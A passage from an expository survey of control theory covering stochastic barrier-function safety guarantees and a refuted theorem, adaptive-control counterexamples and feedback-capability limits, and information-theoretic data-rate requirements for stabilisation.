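for some fixed α between 0 and 1. The margin can shrink by at most a fixed fraction at each step, so it never becomes negative. The function counts as a control barrier function only if such an input exists at every safe state.

In the running example without noise, let h = 3 − |x| and α = 0.5. A deviation of 1 may double to 2, because the margin then falls from 2 to 1, which the condition allows. At 2, another doubling would exceed the limit of 3. The smallest correction that satisfies the condition is an input of −1.5, which moves the state to 2.5. The next correction gives 2.75. The deviation keeps approaching 3 but never reaches it.

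This makes barrier functions useful as safety filters. Another controller, perhaps a learned one, computes an input, and the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. Engineers use such filters on robots, and researchers have adapted them to text generated by language models.

A filter that ignores noise can let the system reach the edge of the safe set. When the filter in the example aims for 2.75, any disturbance above 0.25 carries the state past 3, and with standard noise this happens 40 per cent of the time.

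### The refuted theorem

In continuous time without noise, a common version of the condition is that h must not fall at a rate faster than h, so the system has to slow down as it nears the boundary. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended this to systems with noise by applying the condition to the expected rate of change of h. According to its Theorem 3, if the expected rate is at least −h at every moment, the system stays in the safe set for all time with probability one.

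The journal Automatica published the paper in 2021. The theorem was attractive because it seemed to give certainty without requiring enormous inputs near the boundary. At least five later papers used its guarantee.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem using Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a time t follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance t. Let the state x follow Brownian motion with no control, let the safe set be x ≥ 0, and let h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is never less than −h inside the safe set, so the theorem's condition holds. But Brownian motion is as likely to go down as up. If it starts at 1, the chance that it reaches zero is 32 per cent within one unit of time and 92 per cent within a hundred.

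Clark's proof has a subtle error in how it divides time. It splits time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level, and shows by induction that an inequality holds on each interval between crossings. This proves the inequality for all time only if the intervals together cover all time. They do not, because once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any period afterwards, however short. The crossing times therefore all fall at the same instant, and the induction does not extend beyond it.

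Before the 2023 refutation, Nishimura and Hoshino (*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, 2022) had noticed that Clark's theorem conflicted with a result by Wang, Meng and colleagues (*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, 2021). Under a similar condition, Wang and colleagues had proved only a lower limit on the chance of staying safe, and that limit decays exponentially with time. Clark, who co-wrote the refutation, confirmed in *Author's Reply to 'Comment(s) on "Control barrier functions for stochastic systems"'* (2025) that Theorem 3 is incorrect.

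### How hard the controller must push

So and colleagues also give a condition that does guarantee safety with probability one. Let μ be the expected rate of change of h, and let σ be the strength of the noise in h. The condition is

μ ≥ σ²/h − h²a(h)

where a is any increasing function with a(0) = 0. Near the boundary the last term becomes negligible, so the push away from the boundary must be at least about σ²/h. With σ = 1, the push must be about 10 at a distance of 0.1 and about 100 at a distance of 0.01.

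So and colleagues prove that the push must grow fast enough near the boundary to keep the system from reaching it. Some authors had assumed that any push that grows without limit would be enough. With σ = 1, a push of 1/√h grows without limit near the boundary, but the system still has a positive chance of reaching it. With a push of γ/h, the system never reaches the boundary if γ is at least 1/2, but may reach it if γ is smaller. The repaired condition therefore requires about twice the minimum push.

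No real actuator can satisfy this condition if the noise stays strong up to the boundary. Wang and colleagues give the example of a system whose state x grows without any input and must stay below 1. An input close to −1 is enough near the limit when there is no noise, but with noise, the input needed to guarantee that x stays below 1 goes to minus infinity as x approaches 1.

The repaired theorem also assumes that the controller can react instantly. A digital controller acts in steps, so however hard it pushes, the next disturbance arrives before it can act again. If the safe set is bounded and the noise follows a bell curve, the controller is certain to fail eventually. Certain safety is easier to achieve if the noise fades out at the boundary, because the required push σ²/h can then stay bounded.

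### Systems that switch at random

Randomness can also affect the growth factor itself. Suppose it switches between two values, or modes, with probability p at each step, and the controller cannot see which mode is active. Guo reports that some feedback law keeps the mean square of the state bounded if and only if

C × P < 1

where C is the squared difference between the two growth factors and P = p(1 − p). Guo interprets C as a measure of the system's complexity and P as a measure of the uncertainty about it.

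The condition follows from a short calculation. When the deviation is large, the controller can work out the last mode from how the state moved, but it can't know the next one, so its best input cancels the average of the possible growth factors. The mean of x² is then multiplied at each step by the variance of the growth factor, which is C × P. The mean square settles down if C × P is below 1 and grows without bound otherwise.

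With growth factors of 0.5 and 3.5, which differ by 3, C = 9. If p = 0.5, then C × P is 2.25 and no feedback law works. The input u = −2x cancels the average growth but leaves either −1.5x or 1.5x. If p = 0.1, the product is 0.81 and control is possible. After a step in the 3.5 mode, for example, the best input is −3.2x, which leaves 0.3x nine times out of ten and −2.7x otherwise.

The average size of the growth factors doesn't matter, because the controller can cancel any growth it can predict. Factors of 100 and 103 are no harder to control than 0.5 and 3.5 if the actuator has no limit. Frequent switching can also be predictable. With p = 0.9 the modes alternate almost regularly, so control is as easy as with p = 0.1. If the growth factors differ by less than 2, control is possible for every p.

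If a system fails Guo's condition, its mean square deviation cannot stay bounded, but individual runs do not always diverge. With p = 0.5, the rule u = −3.5x cancels the growth in half of all steps and leaves −3x in the others, so the deviation keeps returning to the level of the noise. The chance that the rule fails to cancel the growth ten times in a row is only 1 in 1,024, but such a streak multiplies the deviation by 59,049. These rare excursions make the mean square grow without limit, although a typical deviation stays moderate. Whether such a system counts as controlled depends on how much harm the excursions do.

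### Optimal control and model error

An engineer who knows the probability distribution of the noise can look for the controller with the best average performance. For linear systems with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, this controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements with the smallest possible mean squared error, and a linear-quadratic regulator uses that estimate to choose the input. Together they form the LQG controller, which achieves the lowest possible average penalty on deviations and inputs.

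The linear-quadratic regulator has guaranteed stability margins in continuous time when it measures the whole state exactly. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, published by John Doyle in 1978, showed that no margins are guaranteed when the regulator has to rely on a Kalman filter to estimate the state.

Doyle proved this using an example with two state variables, one input and one noisy measurement. Two numbers set the strength of the disturbance and the weight of the penalty on deviations. If both are 60, an actuator that pushes just over 1 per cent harder than the model predicts is enough to make the loop unstable. Larger values shrink this tolerance towards zero, so no minimum margin holds for all LQG controllers.

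The LQG optimization assumes that the model is exact and noise is the only source of error, so the optimal controller may not tolerate errors in the model. Many LQG controllers do have good stability margins, but the engineer has to check each design.

### Guarantees on averages

To prove that an average stays bounded, engineers relax the Lyapunov condition so that V has to fall only on average, and only when the state is far from the target. Close to the target, noise may push V up. *Stability and performance of stochastic predictive control* (Chatterjee and Lygeros, 2013) reviews several such results.

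One of them applies easily to the running example with u = −1.5x and standard noise. Let V = x². The expected value of V after one step is x²/4 + 1, which is less than x²/2 when |x| is above 2 and at most 2 otherwise. The theorem then guarantees that after t steps the mean of x² is at most x₀²/2ᵗ + 4, where x₀ is the starting deviation. The first term shrinks towards zero, leaving a long-run bound of 4. This bound is loose, since the exact long-run mean is 4/3, but the same method works for nonlinear systems in which nobody can calculate the exact value.

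### Guarantees that weaken with time

When even one exit from the safe set would be unacceptable, engineers use finite-horizon guarantees, which limit the probability of leaving the set within K steps. In *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the designer specifies the time limit and an acceptable exit probability, then looks for a controller that meets both.

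For the running example with u = −2x, standard noise and no actuator limit, the exit probabilities are as follows.

| Steps | Largest safe deviation 3 | Largest safe deviation 4 | Largest safe deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 47% | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 44% |

With bell-curve noise, a modest increase in the safe range buys a great deal of time.

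In more complicated systems, engineers usually have to settle for an upper limit on the exit probability. Mestres and colleagues require that, from every safe state, the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is at most δ. The chance of staying safe for H steps is then at least (1 − δ)^H. If δ is 10 per cent, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 12 per cent. A guarantee of 99 per cent over 1,000 steps requires a δ of about 1 in 100,000.

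Other bounds decrease linearly with the number of steps. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in the unsafe region, starts at no more than η, and rises by at most β per step on average. The chance of staying safe for N steps is then at least 1 − (η + βN). With η = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, this bound is 89 per cent for 1,000 steps and reaches zero at 9,900. If β were zero, the bound would stay at 1 − η for any number of steps, but no function can achieve this with η below 1 when unbounded noise is certain to push the system out of the safe region eventually.

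These bounds can greatly overstate the risk because they use only part of the information about the noise. In the running example, the bound uses only the fact that the mean of x² is 1, and it limits the chance of a deviation of 3 or more to one in nine (about 11 per cent) per step. The true chance is 0.27 per cent. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner and colleagues obtain tighter limits in many cases by also using the variance of the change in h and a cap on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step. With bell-curve noise there is generally no such cap, so the tighter limits require an extra assumption.

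Mestres and colleagues tested their method on a four-legged robot that had to cross a three-metre course with a slippery, sloping ramp. With a filter that assumed no disturbance, the robot repeatedly slid out of the safe area. A filter based on 5,000 recorded steps kept it safe in four of five runs. Accounting for noise helped, but five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

Stronger guarantees need much more data. In a simulated version of the task, one of the methods needed 113 samples of the disturbance to support a δ of 10 per cent with 99 per cent confidence at each step. By the same formula, a 99 per cent probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps, with 99 per cent confidence overall, would take about 2.5 million. The samples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the disturbances the robot will meet later.

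An operator can renew a finite-horizon guarantee. If an inspection shows that the system is still in a safe state and the noise hasn't changed, the same calculation covers the next period. But the risks accumulate. A machine with a 99.9 per cent chance of staying safe in each hour has only a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for 1,000 hours.

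## Controlling a system whose behaviour is unknown

An engineer who doesn't know a system's law can try to learn it while controlling the system, which is called adaptive control. At each step the controller estimates the law from everything observed so far, then applies the input that would be right if the estimate were exact.

Suppose the growth factor in the running example is an unknown number a, so that x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the disturbance w is at most 0.5 in size. The true value of a is 2, but the controller's first guess is 0. The deviation starts at 10. Because its guess is 0, the controller applies no input, and the deviation grows to 20.5 if the disturbance is 0.5. Dividing 20.5 by 10 gives a new estimate of 2.05. The controller now applies u = −2.05 × 20.5, which brings the deviation to about −1, plus the next disturbance.

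The loop corrects itself because a large deviation makes the disturbance small by comparison. After a step from x, the estimate of the growth factor a is wrong by at most 0.5/|x|, so the growth that makes the system dangerous also lowers this limit on the error. With a longer record, the controller can use least squares, which picks the value of a with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors.

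Guo describes a well-developed theory of this kind for linear systems with unknown parameters. It extends to nonlinear systems whose law is a sum of known functions with unknown weights, as long as the functions grow no faster than linearly. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), the classic proofs also assume that the engineer knows the delay before an input takes effect, the sign of that effect, and an upper limit on how many past inputs and outputs matter.

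### Rohrs's counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable under assumptions like these. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that every physical system violates these assumptions because it has fast dynamics that the model leaves out. They showed by simulation how badly the controllers could fail.

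In the main example, the controller was designed for a system with one variable that decays at a rate of 1 per second. The simulated system had two further variables, which settled about 15 times faster, so an engineer might reasonably have ignored them. The controller fed the output back through an adjustable gain that started at 0.65. Any higher gain would be safe in the one-variable system, but with the two extra variables the loop becomes unstable above a gain of about 17.

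The controller adjusted its gain at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the output. If a sensor has a constant error, some tracking error remains whatever the gain is, so the gain keeps changing in the same direction. When Rohrs and colleagues added a constant disturbance of 3 to the measurement, the output settled and looked steady for a long time while the gain kept climbing, until the loop became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and halving the disturbance makes it take about four times as long.

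They also found that the system could become unstable more quickly. At 16.1 radians per second, the lag through the loop reached half a cycle, so the correction reinforced the oscillation. A target signal oscillating at this frequency made the system unstable while the gains were still at values that would have been safe if held constant. With a target oscillating at 8 radians per second, the system remained stable.

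Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. When a journal published the work under the same title (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), the editor noted that it had spurred years of discussion and added a commentary by Åström.

One remedy is to cap the gain. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that a cap keeps all signals bounded for a class of systems that includes Rohrs's example. The engineer must know a bound on the unknown parameter, and the loop, including its unmodelled part, must be stable when the gain is at the cap. In discrete time, *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) uses the small-gain condition to show that an adaptive loop can tolerate unmodelled dynamics if they are small enough. These results repair the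 original guarantee, but the engineer must know something about the size of what the model omits.

### One unknown number and the limit at b = 4

In Rohrs's examples the model had the wrong form. Adaptive control can also fail when the form is exactly right and only one number is unknown, as in Guo's system

y(t+1) = θf(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

where θ is the unknown number, f grows like |y|^b and the noise follows a bell curve. If b is 4 or more, no feedback law can rule out a runaway, which would be faster than exponential. Guo also proves that below 4, a least-squares controller keeps the mean square of the output bounded, and that the total squared error caused by not knowing θ grows only like the logarithm of time.

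Without noise the problem is trivial for any b, because a single step from a state where f is not zero reveals θ exactly.

With noise of size about 1, a step from y(t−1) leaves an error of about 1/y(t−1)^b in the estimate of θ. At the next step the system multiplies that error by y(t)^b. Ignoring the new noise, the result is roughly

y(t+1) = (y(t)/y(t−1))^b

Suppose an unlucky start produces outputs of 10 and then 100. With b = 3, the next outputs are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1, so the system recovers. With b = 4, they are about 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶. The estimate of θ keeps improving, with errors of about 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶, but each error is multiplied by the fourth power of the latest output, which grows faster than the error shrinks.

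To see where the number 4 comes from, let z be the logarithm of y. The rule becomes z(t+1) = b(z(t) − z(t−1)), and its solutions depend on the roots of r² − br + b = 0. When b is below 4, the roots are complex, so z oscillates and any growth eventually reverses. When b is 4 or more, the roots are real and greater than 1, so z can grow forever.

Li and Xie show in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control* that the same limit of 4 applies when the noise is bounded, rather than following a bell curve, and the guarantee must cover the worst case.

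The limit on growth is lower when more numbers are unknown. Guo gives a test for systems with several terms, each an unknown number times a different power of y. Feedback can stabilise a system whose only unknown term grows like y³, but if a second unknown term grows like y^2.5, the mean square goes to infinity under every feedback law. If the fastest term grows even slightly faster than linearly, stabilisation is impossible with enough unknown terms.

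### An unknown law with a limited slope

The threshold of 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, applies when the engineer doesn't even know the form of the law. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, proved it for the system y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1) with bounded noise, assuming only that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c

for some constant c and every pair of points x and y. The constant allows f to jump. They also proved that below the threshold one feedback law stabilises the whole class, even if the engineer doesn't know the bound on the noise.

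The controller finds the past output nearest to the present one and assumes that f has the same value at both. It cancels that value and aims for the midpoint of the range of outputs seen so far, which makes the next output more likely to land near a point where the controller has already observed f.

Let W be the width of that range and d the distance by which the latest output extended it. The controller's guess about f can be wrong by as much as Ld, apart from noise and jumps, so the next output can land a distance Ld from the midpoint of the range. That is Ld − W/2 beyond the edge.

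Suppose W and d both start at 1. If L = 2, the next extensions are at most 1.5, 1.75 and 1.375, and then the formula gives a negative number, which means that the output has landed inside the range. If L = 3, they can be 2.5, 5.75, 12.6 and 26.9, and the growth never stops. The width follows the equation

W(t+1) = (L + 1/2)W(t) − LW(t−1)

and, as in the problem with one unknown number, control is possible exactly when the solutions oscillate. That happens when L is below 3/2 + √2. Once the outputs stay within a fixed range, they crowd together, so the controller always has a close neighbour to consult and its guesses improve.

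Here, "stabilise" means only that the output stays bounded. With L = 2.9, just inside the limit, the range can widen almost a trillionfold before it stops growing, and no real actuator could supply the inputs needed along the way.

### How often the controller must look

So far the controller has acted once per step, but a physical system keeps moving between measurements. Guo also considers a system in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x) + u. The controller measures the system every h seconds and holds the input constant in between. The engineer knows only that |f(x)| is at most L|x| + c. Here L is the fastest rate at which a large deviation can grow.

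If Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, a single controller can stabilise every system in the class. If Lh is above 7.53, every controller fails on at least one system in the class, and the deviation grows at least as fast as powers of Lh/2. Guo's survey leaves open what happens between these two values.

For a growth rate of 6 per second, like the X-29's, measuring every 0.23 seconds is frequent enough, but measuring every 1.3 seconds is not. This limit exists because the engineer does not know f. If the engineer knew that the system was linear and knew its growth rate, a strong enough actuator could stabilise it at any sampling interval, although longer intervals would give disturbances more time to grow between corrections.

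### The limit falls as dimensions are added

Xie and Guo's proof depends on the outputs lying on a line, where the visited points form an interval, and this no longer holds with more variables. *A limit to the capability of feedback* (2002) covers systems whose next output depends on several past ones. As Guo states the result, stabilisation is impossible for two past outputs once L reaches about 1.8.

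*A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) settles the question for x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1) when x, u and w are lists of d numbers. The input acts directly on every variable. The condition on f is the same as Xie and Guo's, with ordinary distance in d dimensions in place of the absolute value.

Liu turns the problem into an escape game between a controller and an adversary who plays the part of the unknown system. In each round:

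1. The controller looks at all past states and responses and chooses an input u.
2. The adversary sees u and chooses a response r, which stands for f(x) + w.
3. The next state is u + r.

The adversary's responses must be consistent with a single law. Any two responses may differ by at most L times the distance between the states where they occurred, plus a constant. The adversary wins if the states move arbitrarily far from the start while that constant stays finite.

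The adversary can make up the law as the game goes on. A theorem about extending functions shows that some fixed f, with a slope at most slightly above L, would have produced the same responses under some bounded disturbances. The controller therefore also fails on a real system with that f and those disturbances.

A general theorem about infinite games guarantees that, for each value of L, either the controller or the adversary has a winning strategy, so there is an exact threshold, which Liu calls Γ_d. If L is below Γ_d, a single feedback law that does not depend on L stabilises every system in the class. If L is at or above Γ_d, every feedback law fails on some system from every starting point.

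In one dimension, the threshold Γ_d is Xie and Guo's value of 2.91, and it never rises as dimensions are added. In two dimensions it is at least 1.4, and a simple controller works up to that slope by cancelling the response recorded at the nearest past state. Liu proves that the threshold is below 1.141 in 100 dimensions and below 1.01975 in 1,000. For large d it is approximately 1 + (log d)/(2d), which approaches 1 as d grows.

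The threshold falls because more dimensions give the adversary more new directions in which to push the state. On a line, it can push only left or right. In 100 dimensions, it can choose a push perpendicular to the last 49 states and the last 49 responses, so no recent record helps the controller cancel the push in advance. In the strategy behind Liu's figure for 100 dimensions, the pushes grow by at least 12 per cent at every step. Records more than 49 steps old are of little use, because the pushes have grown about 250-fold since then.

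Systems with a slope below 1 need no control to stay bounded. If L is 0.9 and the input is always zero, each step keeps at most 90 per cent of the old deviation. If each step also adds at most 1, the deviation eventually settles to about 10 or less. Feedback therefore helps guarantee boundedness only for slopes between 1 and Γ_d. That range is 1.91 wide in one dimension, less than 0.15 wide in 100 dimensions and less than 0.02 wide in 1,000. If the engineer knows only a limit on the slope of a high-dimensional system, feedback can guarantee boundedness for hardly any systems beyond those that would stay bounded anyway.

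For every feedback law and starting point, Liu constructs a law f that has no jumps and a slope never above Γ_d, yet sends the state to infinity even without noise (w = 0 throughout). An exact measurement reveals f at only one point, whereas in Guo's problem with one unknown number it revealed the whole law. The states in Liu's construction always stay at least a fixed distance apart, so the system never returns to a point where f has been measured.

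### How far these limits reach

The theorems assume a controller that measures the whole state exactly, pushes every variable directly with unlimited force, and has unlimited memory and computing power. A controller without these advantages can do no better, so the impossibility results apply to it too, but the positive results may not. For instance, Liu's theorem gives no guarantee for a machine with ten actuators and a hundred variables, even if its slope is below the threshold.

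The impossibility results also concern the worst case in very large classes of systems, and Xie and Guo themselves remark that most practical systems are not really black boxes.

A little knowledge of the system's structure can raise the limit or remove it. If the engineer knows that f is symmetric, with f(−x) = f(x), every measurement reveals f at two points, and Xie and Guo's threshold rises from 2.91 to 4. If the engineer knows that f is linear, the threshold disappears. An unknown linear system with 1,000 variables may have a slope of 10, far above Liu's limit, but 1,000 measurements in independent directions are enough to identify it, at least approximately. The deviation may become enormous during those measurements, but the controller can then reduce it if the actuators are strong enough.

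The number of variables alone does not determine the threshold. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) studies networks in which every node follows the same unknown function of one variable and the nodes influence one another through links of known weight. If the controllers can observe the whole network, the threshold is 2.91 divided by the largest total weight of the links into any node. Adding nodes does not lower it further, because a measurement at one node also reveals how the others behave.

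Frequent measurement also provides structure. In Liu's problem, the state may jump anywhere between decisions, whereas in a physical system measured often enough, the next state is close to the present one, apart from the effect of the input. For Guo's sampled system with any number of variables and an input for each, the rule u = −x/h keeps every such system bounded if Lh is below 1/2. The input alone would bring the state to zero by the next measurement, and the unknown law has too little time to undo this. The drawback is that the input is large, since halving the sampling interval h doubles the input for a given state.

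*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) gives the broadest of the positive results. It covers many nonlinear models, including neural networks of a known design, whose unknown parameters lie in a known, bounded set. The difference between the predictions of any two models in the set must grow at most linearly with the size of the past inputs and outputs. The controller must also be able to find an input that brings the predicted output to the target, and keeping the output bounded must not require ever larger inputs. Under these conditions, least-squares adaptive control keeps the system stable on average over time, and the mean squared tracking error approaches the noise variance, which is the lowest possible value. The estimated parameters need not approach the true ones, as long as the predictions are good along the path the system takes.

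One of Li's examples shows why the set must be bounded. There is no noise, and the system receives an extra push only when its state is near some unknown value θ. The true θ is 0. Starting from a state of 1, the system would go to 0 by itself and stay there. Suppose the controller always estimates that θ equals the current state. Each estimate fits the earlier measurements perfectly, but the controller counteracts a push that isn't there, and the state doubles at every step. If θ were known to lie between, say, −5 and 5, the state would soon leave the region where the push could occur, and the controller would stop making this mistake.

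Li also lets the true system differ slightly from every model in the set, as it did in Rohrs's examples. The loop remains stable if the difference is small enough, but more data does not remove the resulting tracking error. The effect of Rohrs's fast variables would also have to be small enough, and an engineer who has left them out of the model may not have measured it.

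## How much information a controller needs

The controllers described so far could usually measure the state exactly. But real sensors report a limited number of digits, and the link from sensor to controller may be slow or unreliable. To stabilize an unstable system, a controller needs a minimum flow of information through that link, even when the engineer knows the system's equations perfectly. Engineers measure this flow in bits, using the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

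### Entropy and mutual information

An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. Heads on a fair coin carries one bit, and heads on a coin that always lands heads carries none. The entropy H(X) of a random quantity X is the average information carried by its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it measures how uncertain someone is before observing X. For example, n tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of n bits (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022, *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*). One toss of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

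Mutual information, I(X;C), is the average amount by which learning C reduces the uncertainty about X. Suppose a sensor reports which side of a hidden fair coin is up, but gets it wrong 10 per cent of the time. The report reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it provides 0.53 bits of information. A sensor that is wrong half the time provides no information.

### What a bit of measurement is worth

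Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit on how much feedback can reduce the uncertainty about a system:

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ D + I(X;C)

Here X is the state before the controller acts, X′ is the state afterwards, and C is the action, which may depend on a measurement. D is the largest reduction in entropy that any one action can achieve without a measurement. Each bit the controller gathers about the state can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what open-loop control can.

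Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, has a simple proof. Once the controller has measured the state and picked an action, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller that starts with a narrower range of possible states, so the action can reduce the entropy by at most D. If H(X|C) is the average uncertainty left after the measurement, the average uncertainty after the action is at least H(X|C) − D. An observer who doesn't know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain, so H(X′) is also at least H(X|C) − D. The total reduction, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + D, where H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between X and C.

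In their main example, the system is a single bit, and the controller may only flip it or leave it alone. Neither action reduces uncertainty by itself, so D is zero. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller that can't see it can't reduce the uncertainty. A controller that reads it correctly can flip every 1 and always end with 0, using one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the controller gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

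D must be the maximum over all starting distributions, not only the actual one. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of four states and has two buttons. Button A moves states 1 and 2 to state 1, state 3 to 2, and state 4 to 3. Button B moves states 3 and 4 to state 1, state 1 to 2, and state 2 to 3. Pressing either button without measuring the state reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. But a controller that knows only whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4 can always bring the system to state 1. That one bit of measurement raises the reduction from 0.5 bits to 2. This is consistent with the theorem because button A can remove a full bit when the state is known to be 1 or 2, so D is 1 bit.

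Some actions remove uncertainty without any measurement. For example, a command that sets a bit to 0 whatever its current value removes all uncertainty about it. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, but low entropy doesn't mean that a system is under control, since a machine that is certain to crash also has low entropy.

### Controlling chaos

A system can need constant measurement even if nothing about it is random. Touchette and Lloyd study the logistic map,

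x(t+1) = r x(t)(1 − x(t))

With r = 3.7825, x wanders erratically between 0 and 1, and small differences grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. If x were exactly 0.7356, it would stay there, but even the smallest error would eventually move x away from that value.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke devised a way to hold such a system near its unstable point. The controller waits until x happens to come close to that point, then makes small changes to r that push x back toward it. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation, the controller acted whenever x was between 0.725 and 0.745. It held x near the unstable point from step 50 to step 150, and the erratic motion returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

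Small changes to r can steer x, but they don't stop differences from growing. Every available action therefore increases the uncertainty by about 0.59 bits per step, so the controller must gather at least that much information per step to keep it constant.

The same limit determines how fine the sensor must be. Suppose the controller must keep x within an interval of width 0.01. The sensor divides that interval into pieces, and the controller steers whichever piece contains x back towards the target. The piece stretches by a factor of 1.5 on the way, so it fits back into the interval only if it started no wider than about 0.0066. The sensor's resolution must therefore be at least 1.5 times finer than the interval's width.

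Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories around each of four target points. The controlled range was never narrower than the theorem allows. The range came close to the limit when the sensor rounded its readings, but was clearly wider when the readings had bell-curve noise.

### The data-rate theorem

In the running example, the disturbance w is at most 0.5 in size and the deviation doubles at each step. Suppose the sensor can send one of M messages per step, which is log₂ M bits. If the controller knows that x lies in an interval of width B, a message can narrow the interval to width B/M. The doubling then widens it to 2B/M, and the disturbance adds 1.

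- With two messages (one bit), the width goes from B to B + 1 at every step, so the uncertainty grows without limit.
- With three messages (1.58 bits), the controller can keep x between −1.5 and 1.5.
- With four messages (two bits), it can keep x between −1 and 1.

The controller needs more than one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing, though one bit would be enough without disturbances.

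The data-rate theorem generalises this. A linear system with disturbances needs more than the sum of log₂|λ| bits per step, taken over every growth factor λ larger than 1 in size. Bode's integral contains the same sum, in natural logarithms. A system with one variable that doubles and another that triples needs more than log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits per step. Variables that settle by themselves add nothing, so a system with one doubling variable and a million stable ones needs only slightly more than one bit per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) traces the theorem to work by Wong and Brockett and by Baillieul, and lists versions for many kinds of noise and stability.

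The required rate can be very low. Sahai and Mitter keep the state x of a system with a growth factor of 1.5 between −2 and 2 using one bit per step, the sign of x. The controller pushes by 1.5 in the opposite direction. They also point out an exception to the theorem, in which the growth factor is 4 but each disturbance is either exactly 1 or exactly −1. One bit per step is then enough instead of two, because a controller that knows the starting state can calculate everything except which value the last disturbance took.

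The theorem gives the rate needed to keep the deviation bounded, and good performance requires a higher rate. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) shows that the rate needed for a given level of performance depends on the noise, although the minimum rate that keeps the mean square deviation bounded does not. If the engineer knows the growth factors only approximately, that minimum also depends on the size of the uncertainty, according to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014).

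For a nonlinear system held at a point, Kawan and Yüksel report that the sum uses the growth factors at that point. In the logistic map, very small deviations from the target grow by a factor of 1.78 per step, more than the average over the whole chaotic motion. Keeping x in a very narrow interval around the target therefore takes about 0.83 bits per step instead of 0.59.

### Noisy channels and anytime reliability

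Engineers usually describe a noisy channel by its Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry bits with as few errors as desired if the receiver can wait long enough. Sahai and Mitter show that capacity alone does not determine whether a controller can stabilise a system over the channel.

In their counterexample, the growth factor is 1.5 and each message has a 50 per cent chance of getting lost. A message that arrives gives the exact value of x, so the channel's capacity is infinite. The controller cancels the deviation whenever a message arrives and can do nothing otherwise. As in the systems that switch at random, rare runs of lost messages make the mean of x² grow without limit. Each further loss in a run multiplies x² by 2.25 but only halves the chance of the run. The mean of |x| stays bounded, because each loss multiplies |x| by only 1.5. In the running example, the mean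 of x² stays bounded only if fewer than a quarter of the messages get lost.

While a controller waits for a reliable answer, its old mistakes keep growing. In the running example, the error from a bit misread d steps ago has grown by a factor of 2ᵈ, and its square by 4ᵈ. To keep the mean of x² bounded, the chance that a bit is still wrong must fall roughly fourfold with every step.

Sahai and Mitter call this requirement anytime reliability. The receiver must be able to decode any past bit at any time, with an error probability that shrinks exponentially with the bit's age. A channel's anytime capacity is the highest bit rate it can sustain while the error probability shrinks at a given rate. In the running example, the channel must carry at least one bit per step while the error probability falls fourfold with each step of a bit's age. A slightly better channel is enough if the sensor can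 observe what the controller received.

To prove that this is necessary, Sahai and Mitter show how to send a message through a stabilised system. The sender encodes the message as a series of disturbances and applies them to a simulated copy of the system. Because the controller keeps the state small, its inputs must nearly cancel the effect of the disturbances, so anyone who sees those inputs can work out the message. Each bit becomes easier to read over time because its effect grows.

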